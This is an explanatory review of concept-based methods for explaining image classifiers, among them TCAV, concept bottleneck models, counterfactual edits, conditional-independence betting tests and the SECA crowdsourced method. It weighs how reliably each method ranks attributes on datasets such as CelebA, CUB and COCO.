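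On COCO-Stuff, TCAV also had to learn its concepts from Broden, whose images come from other sources. Tokas and colleagues left out 27 of Broden's 170 concepts, including "eye", "mouth" and "clock", because they were so badly labelled. The remaining labels may also have flaws.

### Ranking by the weights of an imitation

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models come from Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, who wanted to turn an ordinary network into a classifier that people can read. They keep the network up to its last hidden layer, whose activations are $f(x)$, and fit a concept vector $c_i$ for each concept much as TCAV does, from 50 pairs of pictures. A picture's score for the concept is

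$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}.$$

A weighted sum of the concept scores is trained to predict the class, with a penalty that keeps most weights small. The weights show which concepts matter for the prediction. In one example, the class "rose" has weight on the concepts flower, thorns and red. An analyst who has no labelled pictures of stripes can use CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" as the concept vector, provided CLIP is also the network being explained.

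The loss in accuracy depends on the concepts. For skin lesions, accuracy with eight medical concepts nearly matched that of the original network. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 everyday classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts. A hybrid version reaches 68.0% by adding a second predictor that works directly on the activations, but part of the prediction then bypasses the concepts.

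Tokas and colleagues used such models to explain another classifier. They trained the concept model to imitate the classifier's predictions and ranked the concepts by its weights. This ranking describes the concept model, which may reach the same predictions in a different way from the classifier. That difference may explain part of the low agreement in the table.

An imitation can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, the resulting models were about as accurate as models with the same number of named concepts. Enough random projections preserve most of the information in the activations, so the last step can still recover the information required for classification.

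They also used Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn shapes whose correct concept labels are known. With concept vectors fitted to pictures that looked quite different from the test pictures, the model classified every shape correctly. When they replaced its last step with the correct rule for getting from concepts to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. The trained last step had evidently learned to compensate for concept scores that didn't measure the concepts they were named after. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 99% to 54%.

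Flipping a random 25% of correct labels did almost no damage, because random mistakes cancel out in training. Consistent mistakes, such as an image-text model reporting a boat whenever an image contains water, do not cancel out. A large weight on "smiling" is therefore weak evidence that smiling matters until someone has checked the "smiling" score against labelled faces from the same dataset.

### What a black patch measures

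Because the reference ranking is made by covering parts of a picture, as Hide and Seek does, Tokas and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use it. They added a coloured block, with one colour per class, to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained a separate classifier on each version. As the block becomes more common, a classifier relies less on the real attributes, and its accuracy on pictures without the block falls. A method's average score for the real attributes should also fall.

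Hide and Seek's scores had a correlation of 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff. TCAV's correlations were 0.27 on faces and −0.42 on COCO-Stuff. Correlations for the three versions of concept bottleneck models ranged from −0.84 to 0.71, and for two versions the correlation changed sign between the datasets.

This is useful evidence for Hide and Seek because accuracy on block-free pictures doesn't involve masking. But the experiment tests the overall level of the scores, not their order. Shuffling the 26 scores among the attributes would leave the average unchanged, and the method would still pass. The test also puts TCAV at a disadvantage. TCAV counts positive slopes, and there is no reason to expect that count to fall when a classifier relies less on every attribute.

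The evidence for the order therefore rests on the black patches. But ordinary photographs contain nothing like a flat black region, so the classifier may react to the patch itself, and more strongly to a larger one. A patch over the hair covers far more of the picture than one over an earring, so hair might rank higher for that reason alone. Hide and Seek hides about 7% of the patches whatever the attribute, so patch size probably doesn't explain much of its agreement with the reference.

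A patch that covers one attribute also removes everything else in the same place. Covering the mouth hides a smile, lipstick and the shape of the lips. Covering blond hair removes the hair as well as its colour, but an auditor who asks about blond hair usually wants to know what would happen if the hair were brown. The reference can still give lipstick and smiling different values, because it averages over different faces for each attribute. But that difference may come from other features of people who wear lipstick, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the lipstick.

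Some attributes can't be masked because they don't occupy a specific part of the image. Tokas and colleagues say their method can't handle abstract attributes such as lighting or happiness. Age is a similar problem, since signs of it are spread over the whole face. A ranking made by masking can therefore omit the attribute that matters most, even if it is correct about the attributes it includes.

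### Comparing a picture with its edited twin

The causal concept effect of Goyal and colleagues avoids patches, because it compares the average output with the concept put into the picture and with the concept taken out. Few datasets allow such changes, so they trained a variational autoencoder, a model that learns to generate pictures from a short code. Theirs receives the class label, the concept label and a list of random numbers $z$ that determines the rest of the picture. Generating two pictures with the same $z$ and class, one with the concept and one without, gives a pair that should differ only in the concept. If $G$ is the generator, the estimate over $N$ pairs is

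$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[f(G(z_j, 1)) - f(G(z_j, 0))\big].$$

They tested this on classifiers that tell bathrooms from showers, with an object pasted into different shares of each class. They chose these two scenes because they are easy to confuse. With more distinct scenes, the classifiers ignored the object. They also trained classifiers to tell women from men on selections of CelebA in which blonde hair was more common among the women:

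| Share with the object or blonde hair | Effect | Estimate | Association | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms 60%, showers 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Bathrooms 99%, showers 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Bathrooms 99%, showers 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Women 60%, men 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Women 99%, men 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Women 99%, men 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

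The effect is exact for the scenes because the researchers controlled the pasting. For the faces, they estimated it with StarGAN, another generative model, which is known to change hair colour realistically. Close agreement between two generative models is weaker evidence than agreement with an exact effect, because both models may make the same unwanted changes.

A TCAV score is a share of pictures, so a score of 0.72 and an effect of 0.13 are not on the same scale. A ranking based on TCAV is less reliable because the scores are already close to their maximum. The object's effect doubles from 0.33 to 0.69, while its score rises only from 0.94 to 1.00.

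TCAV and plain association both put the classifiers in the right order. In these experiments, the effect grew with the correlation in the training data, so any measure that tracks the correlation gets the order right. But tracking the correlation doesn't help rank attributes within a single classifier. An attribute that is strongly correlated with the class but that the classifier doesn't use, like the colour of the bars in Goyal and colleagues' first experiment, would rank near the top.

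The estimates are also less reliable when they come from editing real photographs, which an auditor would probably prefer. The autoencoder edits a photograph by inferring $z$ from it and regenerating it with the concept switched. For the strongest bathroom case, this gave 0.35 instead of 0.69. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks that don't need a known answer. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless, randomly assigned label should have none. Their generator passed both on coloured digits, but they note that passing doesn't prove the other estimates correct.

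### Shuffled captions

Diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise, have made realistic changes much easier. *DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) uses one to apply permutation importance, a standard way of ranking the columns of a table, to images. It gives each photograph a caption such as "2 person, 1 couch", shuffles one concept among the captions and generates new pictures from the shuffled captions. The importance of concept $j$ is $a - a_j$, where $a$ is the classifier's performance on pictures generated from the original captions and $a_j$ is its performance on those generated after the shuffle. Because both sets are generated, the generator's general faults partly cancel.

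The DEPICT paper tested classifiers that first detect the concepts and then add them up with known weights, so the reference for importance doesn't depend on covering parts of the image. DEPICT's importances had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones for 100 classifiers of simple shapes, and 0.73 for 15 classifiers of homes and hotels that each relied mainly on one object. For six scene classifiers free to rely on any mix of objects, the correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.66. LIME, a method that marks important regions, scored 0.27 on the same six, so DEPICT had no clear advantage in the case most like ordinary use.

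Jabbour and colleagues checked whether each classifier still works on generated pictures and whether shuffling a concept changes only that concept. Three of the six scene classifiers failed the first check. In chest X-rays, shuffling the patient's age, sex or body mass index clearly lowered performance. But the generated lungs also changed in other ways, and the researchers advise caution about those results.

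Shuffling an attribute across the captions measures how much it affects predictions over the whole dataset. If a share $p$ of the pictures has the attribute, a shuffle changes about $2p(1-p)$ of the captions, which is 50% for a smile on half the faces and 9.5% for eyeglasses on 5% of them. A rare attribute therefore ranks low even if it decides the prediction wherever it occurs. This ranking can differ from Hide and Seek's even when both are correct.

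### Two rankings of "attractive"

Editing images can test attributes that masking can't. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) changed attributes in generated copies of CelebA faces and ranked the attributes by their average effect on an "attractive" classifier. Pale skin raised the prediction most, and baldness lowered it most. Giving faces brown hair changed 10% of the classifier's labels, and 70% of those changes were to "attractive". Giving them both brown hair and pale skin changed 19% of the labels, and 94% of those changes were to "attractive".

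They also tried just brightening the pictures. This changed 19% of the labels, but about equally often in each direction, so a general increase in brightness doesn't explain the result for pale skin. They compared each edited face with an unedited copy from the same generator so that the generator's imperfect reproductions wouldn't count as effects. They still call the method an early prototype that isn't suitable for deployment.

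In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) found a different top five for their own "attractive" classifier: makeup, lipstick, arched eyebrows, a slender nose and not being overweight. They worked in the opposite direction, changing a face inside a generator until the prediction flipped, then measuring which attributes had changed. If lipstick and makeup change together, both get credit, even if the classifier responds to only one. The method also scores only the attributes on its list. One edit for their "male" classifier removed a person's hair below the ears, but CelebA has no label for hair length, so the scores missed the change.

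The two studies used different classifiers, so the disagreement doesn't show that either ranking is wrong. But someone who read only one study would have a very different idea of what such classifiers use than someone who read only the other.

Recent generators can still change several attributes in one edit. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows an example in which a diffusion-based method changes hair colour, gender and makeup in a single edit. It proposes moving along one learned direction at a time instead.

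When an explanation changes one attribute, it isn't always clear which others should stay the same. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), making a person older also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, because age causes both. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (2022) treats the attributes as independent, so the hair would keep its colour. If the classifier also uses grey hair, age will usually rank higher under the first approach, so researchers should state which approach they used when they publish a ranking.

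### Which places in a ranking to believe

A published ranking of face attributes is good enough to decide what to test first. Its top and bottom are most believable for attributes like eyeglasses and hats, which occupy their own part of the picture and can be edited out cleanly. Masking can't establish the order of smiling, lipstick and an open mouth, because all three involve the mouth. Ranking skin tone or age requires edited faces and a check that nothing else changed. For scenes with many objects, even the best correlations are too low for the order to be reliable.

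The order of neighbouring attributes means little in any of these rankings, including the reference rankings. If the fall in probability has a standard deviation of 0.30 across 100 pictures, each average has a standard error of 0.03, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.04. Attributes with measured effects of 0.10 and 0.14 are therefore effectively tied. An engineer who needs to know which matters more has to edit several hundred more faces, ideally testing both attributes on the same faces.

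## Does an attribute matter apart from its companions

Most birds with a yellow breast also have a yellow belly. Even if a classifier relies on only one of the two, a ranking of attributes might put both near the top. To find out whether the breast matters by itself, we need to see how the classifier's output changes when the breast colour changes and the belly colour doesn't. Much of the research on this uses CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

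### A classifier that predicts attributes first

Concept bottleneck models seem to answer the question directly. The post-hoc version adds concepts to a finished network, but the original version, from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, learns them from labels during training. The first part of the model, $g$, turns a photograph into scores for 112 attributes, $\hat c = g(x)$. The second part predicts the species from those scores alone. For birds, it is a single linear layer, so the score of species $k$ is

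$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{112} w_{kj}\,\hat c_j .$$

Raising the score for "yellow breast" by 1 while keeping the other 111 scores fixed changes the species score by exactly $w_{kj}$. The weight therefore appears to show how much the breast matters apart from the belly, and it is the same for every photograph.

There are three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the second part learns from the true attribute labels. In sequential training, it learns from the trained first part's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise the species error plus $\lambda$ times the attribute error. The species error was 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The models got 3.1–3.4% of the attributes wrong.

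The weights are less informative than they look, for two reasons. First, if the labels for "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" agree for every species, the true labels determine only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 3 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0 and 3. CUB has many such near-duplicates. Second, Koh and colleagues gave all the birds of a species the same labels, by majority vote, to remove mistakes. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow counts as having them. In independent training, the second part is therefore trained on at most 200 different combinations of 112 attributes.

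The other problem is that a weight describes the effect of changing a predicted concept's score, which Koh and colleagues emphasise is different from changing the concept in reality. We can use the weight to learn about a bird's breast only if the breast score responds to the breast. Majority-vote labels make this less likely, because a network that recognises a crow by its head can get the wing label right without using the wing.

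### Scores that follow a companion

*Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, by Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, includes a photograph of a bird with its bill edited out. The model still predicts the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. It still predicts two of them confidently when the whole head is removed.

To test this on more than a few pictures, Heidemann and colleagues compared two groups of test photographs for each pair of attributes. In one group, the bird had both attributes or neither, and in the other it had exactly one. A model that detects each attribute separately should be equally accurate on both groups. On CUB, the gap in accuracy was largest for the pairs with the strongest correlations, whether positive or negative. The test requires birds that have one attribute without the other, which are rarest for the pairs that most need testing.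 For a set of German traffic signs, they could test only 18 of 903 pairs.

The researchers then generated pictures of three-dimensional shapes, so that they could control which shapes appeared together. In each training set, two of the six shapes always appeared together or not at all. They tested the networks on pictures where all the shapes were independent:

| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy for the first (%) | Accuracy for the second (%) |
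|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere (a ball with flat faces) | 99.5 | 43.1 |
| Cube and torus | 44.0 | 100.0 |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1 | 78.4 |
| Cone and torus | 67.2 | 77.5 |

In the first two rows, the network learned the torus and used it to predict the other shape. In the last two, it partly learned both. Weaker correlations did less harm. With the full training set, accuracy for the icosphere fell only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, but with less data it fell at weaker correlations. An ordinary test set would have hidden the problem, because its shapes would be correlated in the same way as those in the training set.

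Errors also spread to shapes outside the correlated pair. When cubes always appeared with tori, accuracy for cylinders fell to 77.2%, probably because a network that hasn't learned cubes lacks features it would also use for cylinders. Training a separate network for each shape raised accuracy for cylinders by 21 points, but accuracy for cubes stayed at 44%. To improve accuracy for the pair itself, Heidemann and colleagues gave more weight in training to pictures with only one of the two shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method can't help when every picture has both shapes or neither, and they tried it with only one correlated pair at a time, whereas CUB has 119 pairs with a correlation above 0.6.

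In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether models are local, meaning that each concept's score depends only on the part of the picture that shows the concept. On CUB, they blacked out one body part at a time and measured how much each attribute's predicted probability changed. Hiding the part that an attribute belongs to changed the probability by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. On COCO, a set of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095.

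The average for CUB could be misleading, because most of the 112 attributes are absent from any one bird, and hiding a body part shouldn't make a model predict an attribute that was absent. But Raman and colleagues separately examined tail predictions made with at least 75% confidence, and even large patches didn't change these much. The model evidently infers the tail's colour from the rest of the bird. They suggest that training may encourage this, because the model has to predict the tail's colour even from photographs that don't show it.

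A model's prediction of one attribute can depend on others even when the attributes are uncorrelated in training. Raman and colleagues also trained models on pictures in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. The models identified every shape correctly, but in the deepest models, carefully chosen changes elsewhere in the picture could move a shape's predicted probability by more than 0.9. This is a harsh test, since such changes produce pictures unlike any the model would be given in use. Neither early stopping nor training against such changes fixed the problem without lowering accuracy.

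They recommend training data with many combinations of concepts, smaller models, and newer designs that represent each concept by a vector or a probability distribution instead of a single number. The evidence from CUB for the newer designs is weak. In one design, hiding the right part of the bird moved the predictions by 0.035, and hiding an unrelated part moved them by 0.034. In another, the figures were 0.008 and 0.007. These predictions are steadier but hardly more specific to the right part.

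The case for varied combinations is stronger. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of scene for training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48–50%. An attribute shared by several species appears in several scenes, so the scene is a less reliable clue to that attribute.

### Scores that carry other information about the class

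Leakage means that concept scores contain information about the class beyond the concepts themselves. Suppose crows and ravens had the same attribute labels. A model given only the correct labels could not tell them apart, but joint training could produce a "black wing" score of 0.90 for crows and 0.99 for ravens, and the last layer could use the difference. A large weight on "black wing" would then not mean that ravens have blacker wings.

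Leakage concerns what a score contains, and locality concerns where in the picture the score comes from, so a remedy for leakage may not fix a lack of locality, or the reverse. When Raman and colleagues added a direct connection from the picture to the class, which is a remedy for leakage, the scores remained just as sensitive to changes elsewhere in the picture.

One way to look for leakage is to replace the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should improve the model's final predictions. Koh and colleagues found that this made predictions slightly worse in a model for grading knee X-rays, trained jointly with little weight on the concepts. Independent training should leave the least room for leakage, because the last layer never learns from the predicted concept scores. For birds, it is about 4 points less accurate than joint training.

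Many newer models get their concept scores from an image-text model instead of human labels. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that if the step from features $f(x)$ to concepts is linear, with weights $W_c$, and the step from concepts to classes is too, with weights $W_f$, then

$$W_f W_c f(x) = W f(x),$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier. With enough concepts, it hardly matters what they are. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, such models were over 85% accurate with random strings of letters as concepts, and also with terms from Roman law. (Random concept vectors had a similar result in post-hoc models.)

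Tapli and colleagues propose three changes:

- A non-linear step between the features and the concepts. With this step, replacing relevant concepts by random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.
- Training the last layer to imitate a classifier that has no bottleneck, to recover some of the accuracy that the non-linear step costs. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the classifier it imitates.
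- A check of the concept list before training. It takes the 100 concepts that match a picture best, turns their scores into shares $p_j$ that sum to 1, and computes the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out.

The non-linear step reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Accuracy falls by 25 points to roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%, so scores for random strings must still carry a lot of information about the class. Tapli and colleagues say their models need further testing for leakage.

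The entropy check distinguishes relevant concepts from Roman law more clearly on the ImageNet subset than on CUB. Its maximum for 100 concepts is $\log 100 \approx 4.61$. On the ImageNet subset, relevant concepts scored 3.66 and Roman law 4.50. On CUB, the real bird attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49. The check also can't separate companions, because a yellow breast and a yellow belly would match the same pictures.

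Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared post-hoc models of CUB with human labels. They scored each attribute from −1 to 1 by how well its weights for the 200 species matched the labels people had given those species. Many attributes scored low or below zero, and "black eye" scored −0.63. They also checked whether the bird had the attribute that contributed most to each prediction. The bird had it in 49% of all test photographs, and in 55% of those the model classified correctly.

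These two results are less damning than they seem. Most birds have black eyes, so this attribute does little to distinguish species, and there is no reason to expect its weights to match the labels. An attribute's absence can also support a prediction. When the weight and the score for "white throat" are both negative, their product supports the prediction, but the test counts this as an error.

The location test avoids this difficulty. Aysel and colleagues mapped where the top attribute's score came from and checked whether the most active twelfth of the picture contained the centre of the right body part. It did 13% of the time, compared with about 8% for a randomly placed region of the same size. The most active half of the picture contained the centre 59% of the time. These scores seem to come from the bird as a whole, so the weights can't separate the breast from the belly. Aysel and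 colleagues expect models trained on labels for every photograph to do better.

### Betting that a concept adds something

A different approach leaves the classifier unchanged and tests whether a concept tells us anything about its predictions that the other concepts don't. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) define two kinds of importance. Let $\hat Y$ be the classifier's output for one class, $Z_j$ the score of concept $j$, and $Z_{-j}$ the scores of all the other concepts on the list. A concept is globally important unless

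$$\hat Y \perp Z_j ,$$

which means that the output and the concept score are statistically independent. It is globally conditionally important unless

$$\hat Y \perp Z_j \mid Z_{-j},$$

which means that they are independent among pictures with the same scores for everything else.

The invented face classifier responds only to eyeglasses. Hats are still globally important, because 90% of the faces with hats are in the class and only 10% of the faces without hats are. But the classifier puts every face with eyeglasses in the class and no face without eyeglasses, whether or not the face has a hat. Hats are therefore not conditionally important.

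Teneggi and Sulam test for both kinds of importance by betting. The analyst starts with a wealth of $K_0 = 1$ and bets against the claim that the concept is unimportant. After picture $t$, the wealth is

$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the share of the wealth that the analyst bets and $\kappa_t$, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. Each round compares real data with a fake version in which somebody has replaced the concept's score. In the global test, the replacement comes from another picture. In the conditional test, it is a random draw from the scores that the concept has in pictures with the same other scores. The payoff is positive when the real data fit the pattern in earlier pictures better than the fake data do.

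If the concept adds nothing, real and fake data look alike, and the average payoff is zero however the analyst bets. In such a fair game, the average wealth can't rise above 1. If more than 5% of players ever reached a wealth of 20, they could all stop there and the average would be above 1. More generally,

$$\mathbb{P}(K_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha .$$

An analyst who declares a concept important once the wealth reaches 20 will therefore mislabel an unimportant concept at most 5% of the time. Unlike with an ordinary significance test, this limit holds even if they check after every picture and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

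The test also ranks concepts by how few rounds they need to pass the threshold. If the analyst always bets half of their wealth, a payoff of 0.4 each time increases the wealth by 20% per round, so it passes 20 after 17 rounds. With a payoff of 0.1, it takes 62 rounds. With 20 concepts, some would pass by chance, so Teneggi and Sulam raise the threshold to 400 for the first concept, 200 for the second, and so on. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%.

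### What the bets found

Teneggi and Sulam first used pictures with a known structure. They trained a network to count coloured digits in a grid, where the number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes, and the number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros. Blue zeros were thus associated with red threes, but added no information about them once the number of green fives was known. The conditional test kept false alarms about blue zeros within the 5% limit. With only 100 pictures, however, it ranked the irrelevant blue twos above green fives. One version of the test, which could detect only simple patterns, almost never found any digit conditionally important, so a negative result may only mean that the test was too weak.

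They then tested eight image-text models on photographs of ten animals. For each animal, they used ten attributes it has, such as "stripes" for tigers, and ten it lacks, such as "flippers". Most attributes were globally important. Fewer passed the conditional test, and those that did took longer to pass.

Teneggi and Sulam judged the rankings by the share of the top ten attributes that the animal really has. This share was 0.65 for the global test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for the weights of post-hoc bottleneck models. A random order would score 0.50, so the conditional ranking did little better than chance by this measure. The measure is questionable, because "flippers" could matter to a tiger classifier as evidence against a tiger.

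Agreement between the eight models' rankings averaged 0.50 for the global test, 0.46 for the conditional test and 0.36 for the bottleneck weights, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. On ten easy ImageNet classes, the figures were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.45, and the top places were more stable than the lower ones when the number of pictures changed. For birds, Teneggi and Sulam tested only single photographs, so their results don't show which attributes matter for a whole species.

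### What the guarantee covers

The 5% limit for the conditional test assumes that the fake scores come from the correct distribution. Nobody knows this distribution for real photographs, because no two have exactly the same 19 other scores. Teneggi and Sulam drew from similar pictures instead, and set the range of similarity so that about 2,000 pictures effectively contributed. One of their datasets has 9,469 training pictures in ten classes, so 2,000 is about two classes' worth. If the pictures are too different, the fake scores will look wrong, and the analyst can win the bet even when the concept adds nothing.

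The test also controls for the other concepts only as well as the scores measure them. If the eyeglasses score in the invented example is wrong for a random 10% of faces, then among faces scored as having eyeglasses, the classifier puts 99% of those with hats in the class and 50% of those without. The test would correctly find hats conditionally important, because a hat helps to show whether the eyeglasses are really there, although removing a hat never changes a prediction. In the animal experiment, the scores came from an image-text model's match between a picture and a word such as "fierce", and their errors are probably neither small nor random.

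Even with perfect scores, a statistical dependence between an attribute and a prediction doesn't show that the attribute affects the prediction. In the digit experiment, the single-picture version of the test found that green fives mattered to the predicted number of red threes whenever the picture also contained orange threes. Saliency maps highlighted only the red threes, which Teneggi and Sulam count as a weakness of the maps. But guessing the number of red threes from the other digits gives the right answer only 90% of the time, and the network was more than 99% accurate, so it must have been counting the red threes. Erasing a green five would probably have changed nothing. The test detected a pattern in how the researchers had made the pictures, which the network reproduced by answering correctly.

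The conditional test can also miss concepts that have an effect. If every bird in the data with a yellow breast has a yellow belly and vice versa, neither attribute adds information once the other is known, so neither will test as important, even if the classifier relies on both. Adding "yellow underparts" to a list that already has "yellow belly" can make both test as unimportant. A conditional result therefore applies only to the list of concepts tested.

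To separate the effects of two attributes, an analyst should first count the bird photographs that have one without the other. If there are a few hundred, a reasonable start is to compare the classifier's predictions for them with those for similar birds that have both attributes, though the birds may differ in other ways. If there are almost none, neither the weights of a bottleneck model nor a conditional test can separate the two attributes. The analyst then has to make the missing pictures, for example by recolouring a yellow breast and leaving the belly yellow. The resulting change in the prediction also measures the effect of breast colour directly.

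## Which combinations of things does a class rely on

Attributes can be hard to study one at a time because they nearly always occur together, like a bird's yellow breast and yellow belly, or because they matter only in combination. An ambulance classifier might require both a cross and a flashing light, respond to either one, or treat a coloured stripe as a sign of an ambulance only when there is also a light. SECA, the crowdsourced method of Balayn and colleagues, turns images into a table and uses ordinary statistics to look for such combinations.

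### From pictures to a table

SECA starts by making a saliency map for each picture, so that people only have to label what seems to have influenced the prediction. Annotators draw boxes around the marked regions and write down what each box contains and its properties, such as a cross that is orange. They choose their own words, so the software corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings, such as "belly" and "stomach". This step ignores context, and it grouped lobster antennas with words for network equipment. The result is a table with a row for each picture and a column for each concept, containing a 1 if the concept was salient in that picture and a 0 if it wasn't. "Cross", "orange" and "orange cross" each get a column.

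The last step compares the columns with the classifier's predictions. In an invented example, the classifier labels 150 pictures as ambulances and 150 as vans, and a cross is salient in 90 of the ambulances and 15 of the vans. If crosses had nothing to do with the prediction, we would expect the 105 pictures with a cross to split evenly, with 52.5 in each class. The chi-square statistic takes the squared difference between each actual and expected count, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

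$$\chi^2 = 2\cdot\frac{37.5^2}{52.5} + 2\cdot\frac{37.5^2}{97.5} \approx 82.4 .$$

Values above 3.84 occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so SECA would keep the cross. Chi-square also grows with the number of pictures, which makes it a poor measure of strength. SECA therefore ranks concepts by Cramér's V, which for a yes-or-no concept and $n$ pictures is

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2/n} = \sqrt{82.4/300} \approx 0.52 .$$

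V is 0 if the concept and the prediction are unrelated. With two classes, V is 1 if the concept is salient in every picture of one class and in none of the other.

To find combinations, SECA adds columns for the absence of a concept (NOT) and for pairs of concepts (AND). Suppose a flashing light has the same counts as the cross, and the two are salient together in 75 ambulances and no vans. Then V for "cross AND light" is 0.58, higher than for either alone. But a classifier that adds up separate evidence from the cross and the light could produce the same counts, so the higher V doesn't show that the classifier needs both.

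For longer combinations, SECA uses association rules and decision trees. It scores an association rule by its lift, which is the class's share of the matching pictures divided by its share of all pictures. In one test on pedestrians, the rule "long AND gray AND black" had a lift of 1.8 for women. With two equally common classes, this means about 90% of the matching pictures were in that class. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions. One branch identified pictures without a salient "long", "ear", "background", "black" or "road" as men with 96% accuracy, but it contained only 25 of the 300 pictures. With 78 concepts and 300 pictures, a tree can easily find such patterns by chance, and Balayn and colleagues recommend using only its first few levels when data are scarce.

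### Planted combinations

Balayn and colleagues planted four kinds of text in pictures of pedestrians and trained a network on each version to tell women from men. SECA found the planted signal every time. When the text included the time of day for only one sex, V was 0.93 for both "hour" and "minute", compared with 0.24 for "day", which was in the text for both sexes. When the text was white for women and yellow for men, V was 0.83 for white and 0.94 for yellow.

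The other two signals were combinations. In one, the women's pictures had either a date alone or a date with both a time and a city, while the men's had a date with either a time or a city, but not both. If these versions are equally common, neither the city nor the time alone helps predict the class. Three of the four combinations of city and time were at the top of SECA's list, with V between 0.45 and 0.50. These values are high given that V can only reach about 0.58 here, because each combination occurs in only half the pictures of one class. In the other signal, women's time stamps had the same colour as men's plain dates, and men's time stamps had the same colour as women's plain dates. SECA again found the pairs, with V at 0.60 for "yellow hour" and 0.52 for "white hour".

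SECA found the city combinations, which is a little puzzling because, according to its description, it combines only concepts that are significant on their own. With equal shares, neither the city nor the time would be. Perhaps the sample was uneven, or the researchers tried every pair. Trying every pair is less likely to miss such combinations but produces more false alarms. With 78 concepts there are 3,003 pairs, and about 150 would pass a 5% test by chance if none of them mattered. Balayn and colleagues report only concepts with a V of at least 0.2. With 300 pictures, an unrelated pair reaches that value about once in 2,000 tests, so only one or two would pass.

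They also planted a signal without adding text, by selecting pictures in which every man faced the camera and every woman faced away. SECA then listed hair for the women and the neck, cheek, jaw and nose for the men, with V up to about 0.7. For a network trained on an ordinary selection of pictures, "long hair" and "short hair" were significant, but "hair" alone wasn't.

The evidence from less artificial cases is weaker. Balayn and colleagues took a network trained on all of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on only three classes (great white sharks, lobsters and tench, a freshwater fish often photographed in an angler's hands). They expected this to make the network rely more on backgrounds, and they report that water, grass, trees and plates became relevant. But water (0.60) and white plates (0.31) already appear in their results for the original network, so only grass (0.58) and trees (0.47)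 are clearly new. They also didn't swap the backgrounds to check whether the fine-tuned network depended on them more.

For ambulances and vans, SECA found a combination that a list of single concepts would have missed. Stripes were the strongest sign of an ambulance (V = 0.50), but stripes without a flashing light were associated with vans (V = 0.44).

Balayn and colleagues compared these lists with those from ACE, which discovers concepts without labels. ACE found mostly colours, often ones common in both classes. Grey, for instance, was salient in 59% of the women's pictures and 68% of the men's. But the researchers themselves decided which of ACE's groups of patches were recognisable. They also annotated the 300 pictures per task that SECA used, presumably knowing which signals they had planted.

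Paid crowd workers found water, grass, trees and plates in the fish pictures. But at the finest level of detail, only 48% of the workers' concepts matched the researchers', and the workers found 61% of the concepts on the researchers' list. Much of the disagreement was about wording. For example, the workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the researchers had written "shellfish".

### What the table can get wrong

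Without the saliency maps, SECA would measure only which things appear in pictures of each class. The maps are supposed to remove whatever the classifier ignores, so errors in the maps lead to errors in the table. In the test with cities and times, "coat" had a V of 0.19, apparently because coats were next to the planted text and the maps marked both.

Even a perfect saliency map can't rule out a property the network doesn't use if that property belongs to a region the network does use. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars, a correct map would mark the bar, and an annotator would write "bar, red". Colour matched orientation for 90% of the bars, so V for "red" would be 0.80 even though the network didn't use colour.

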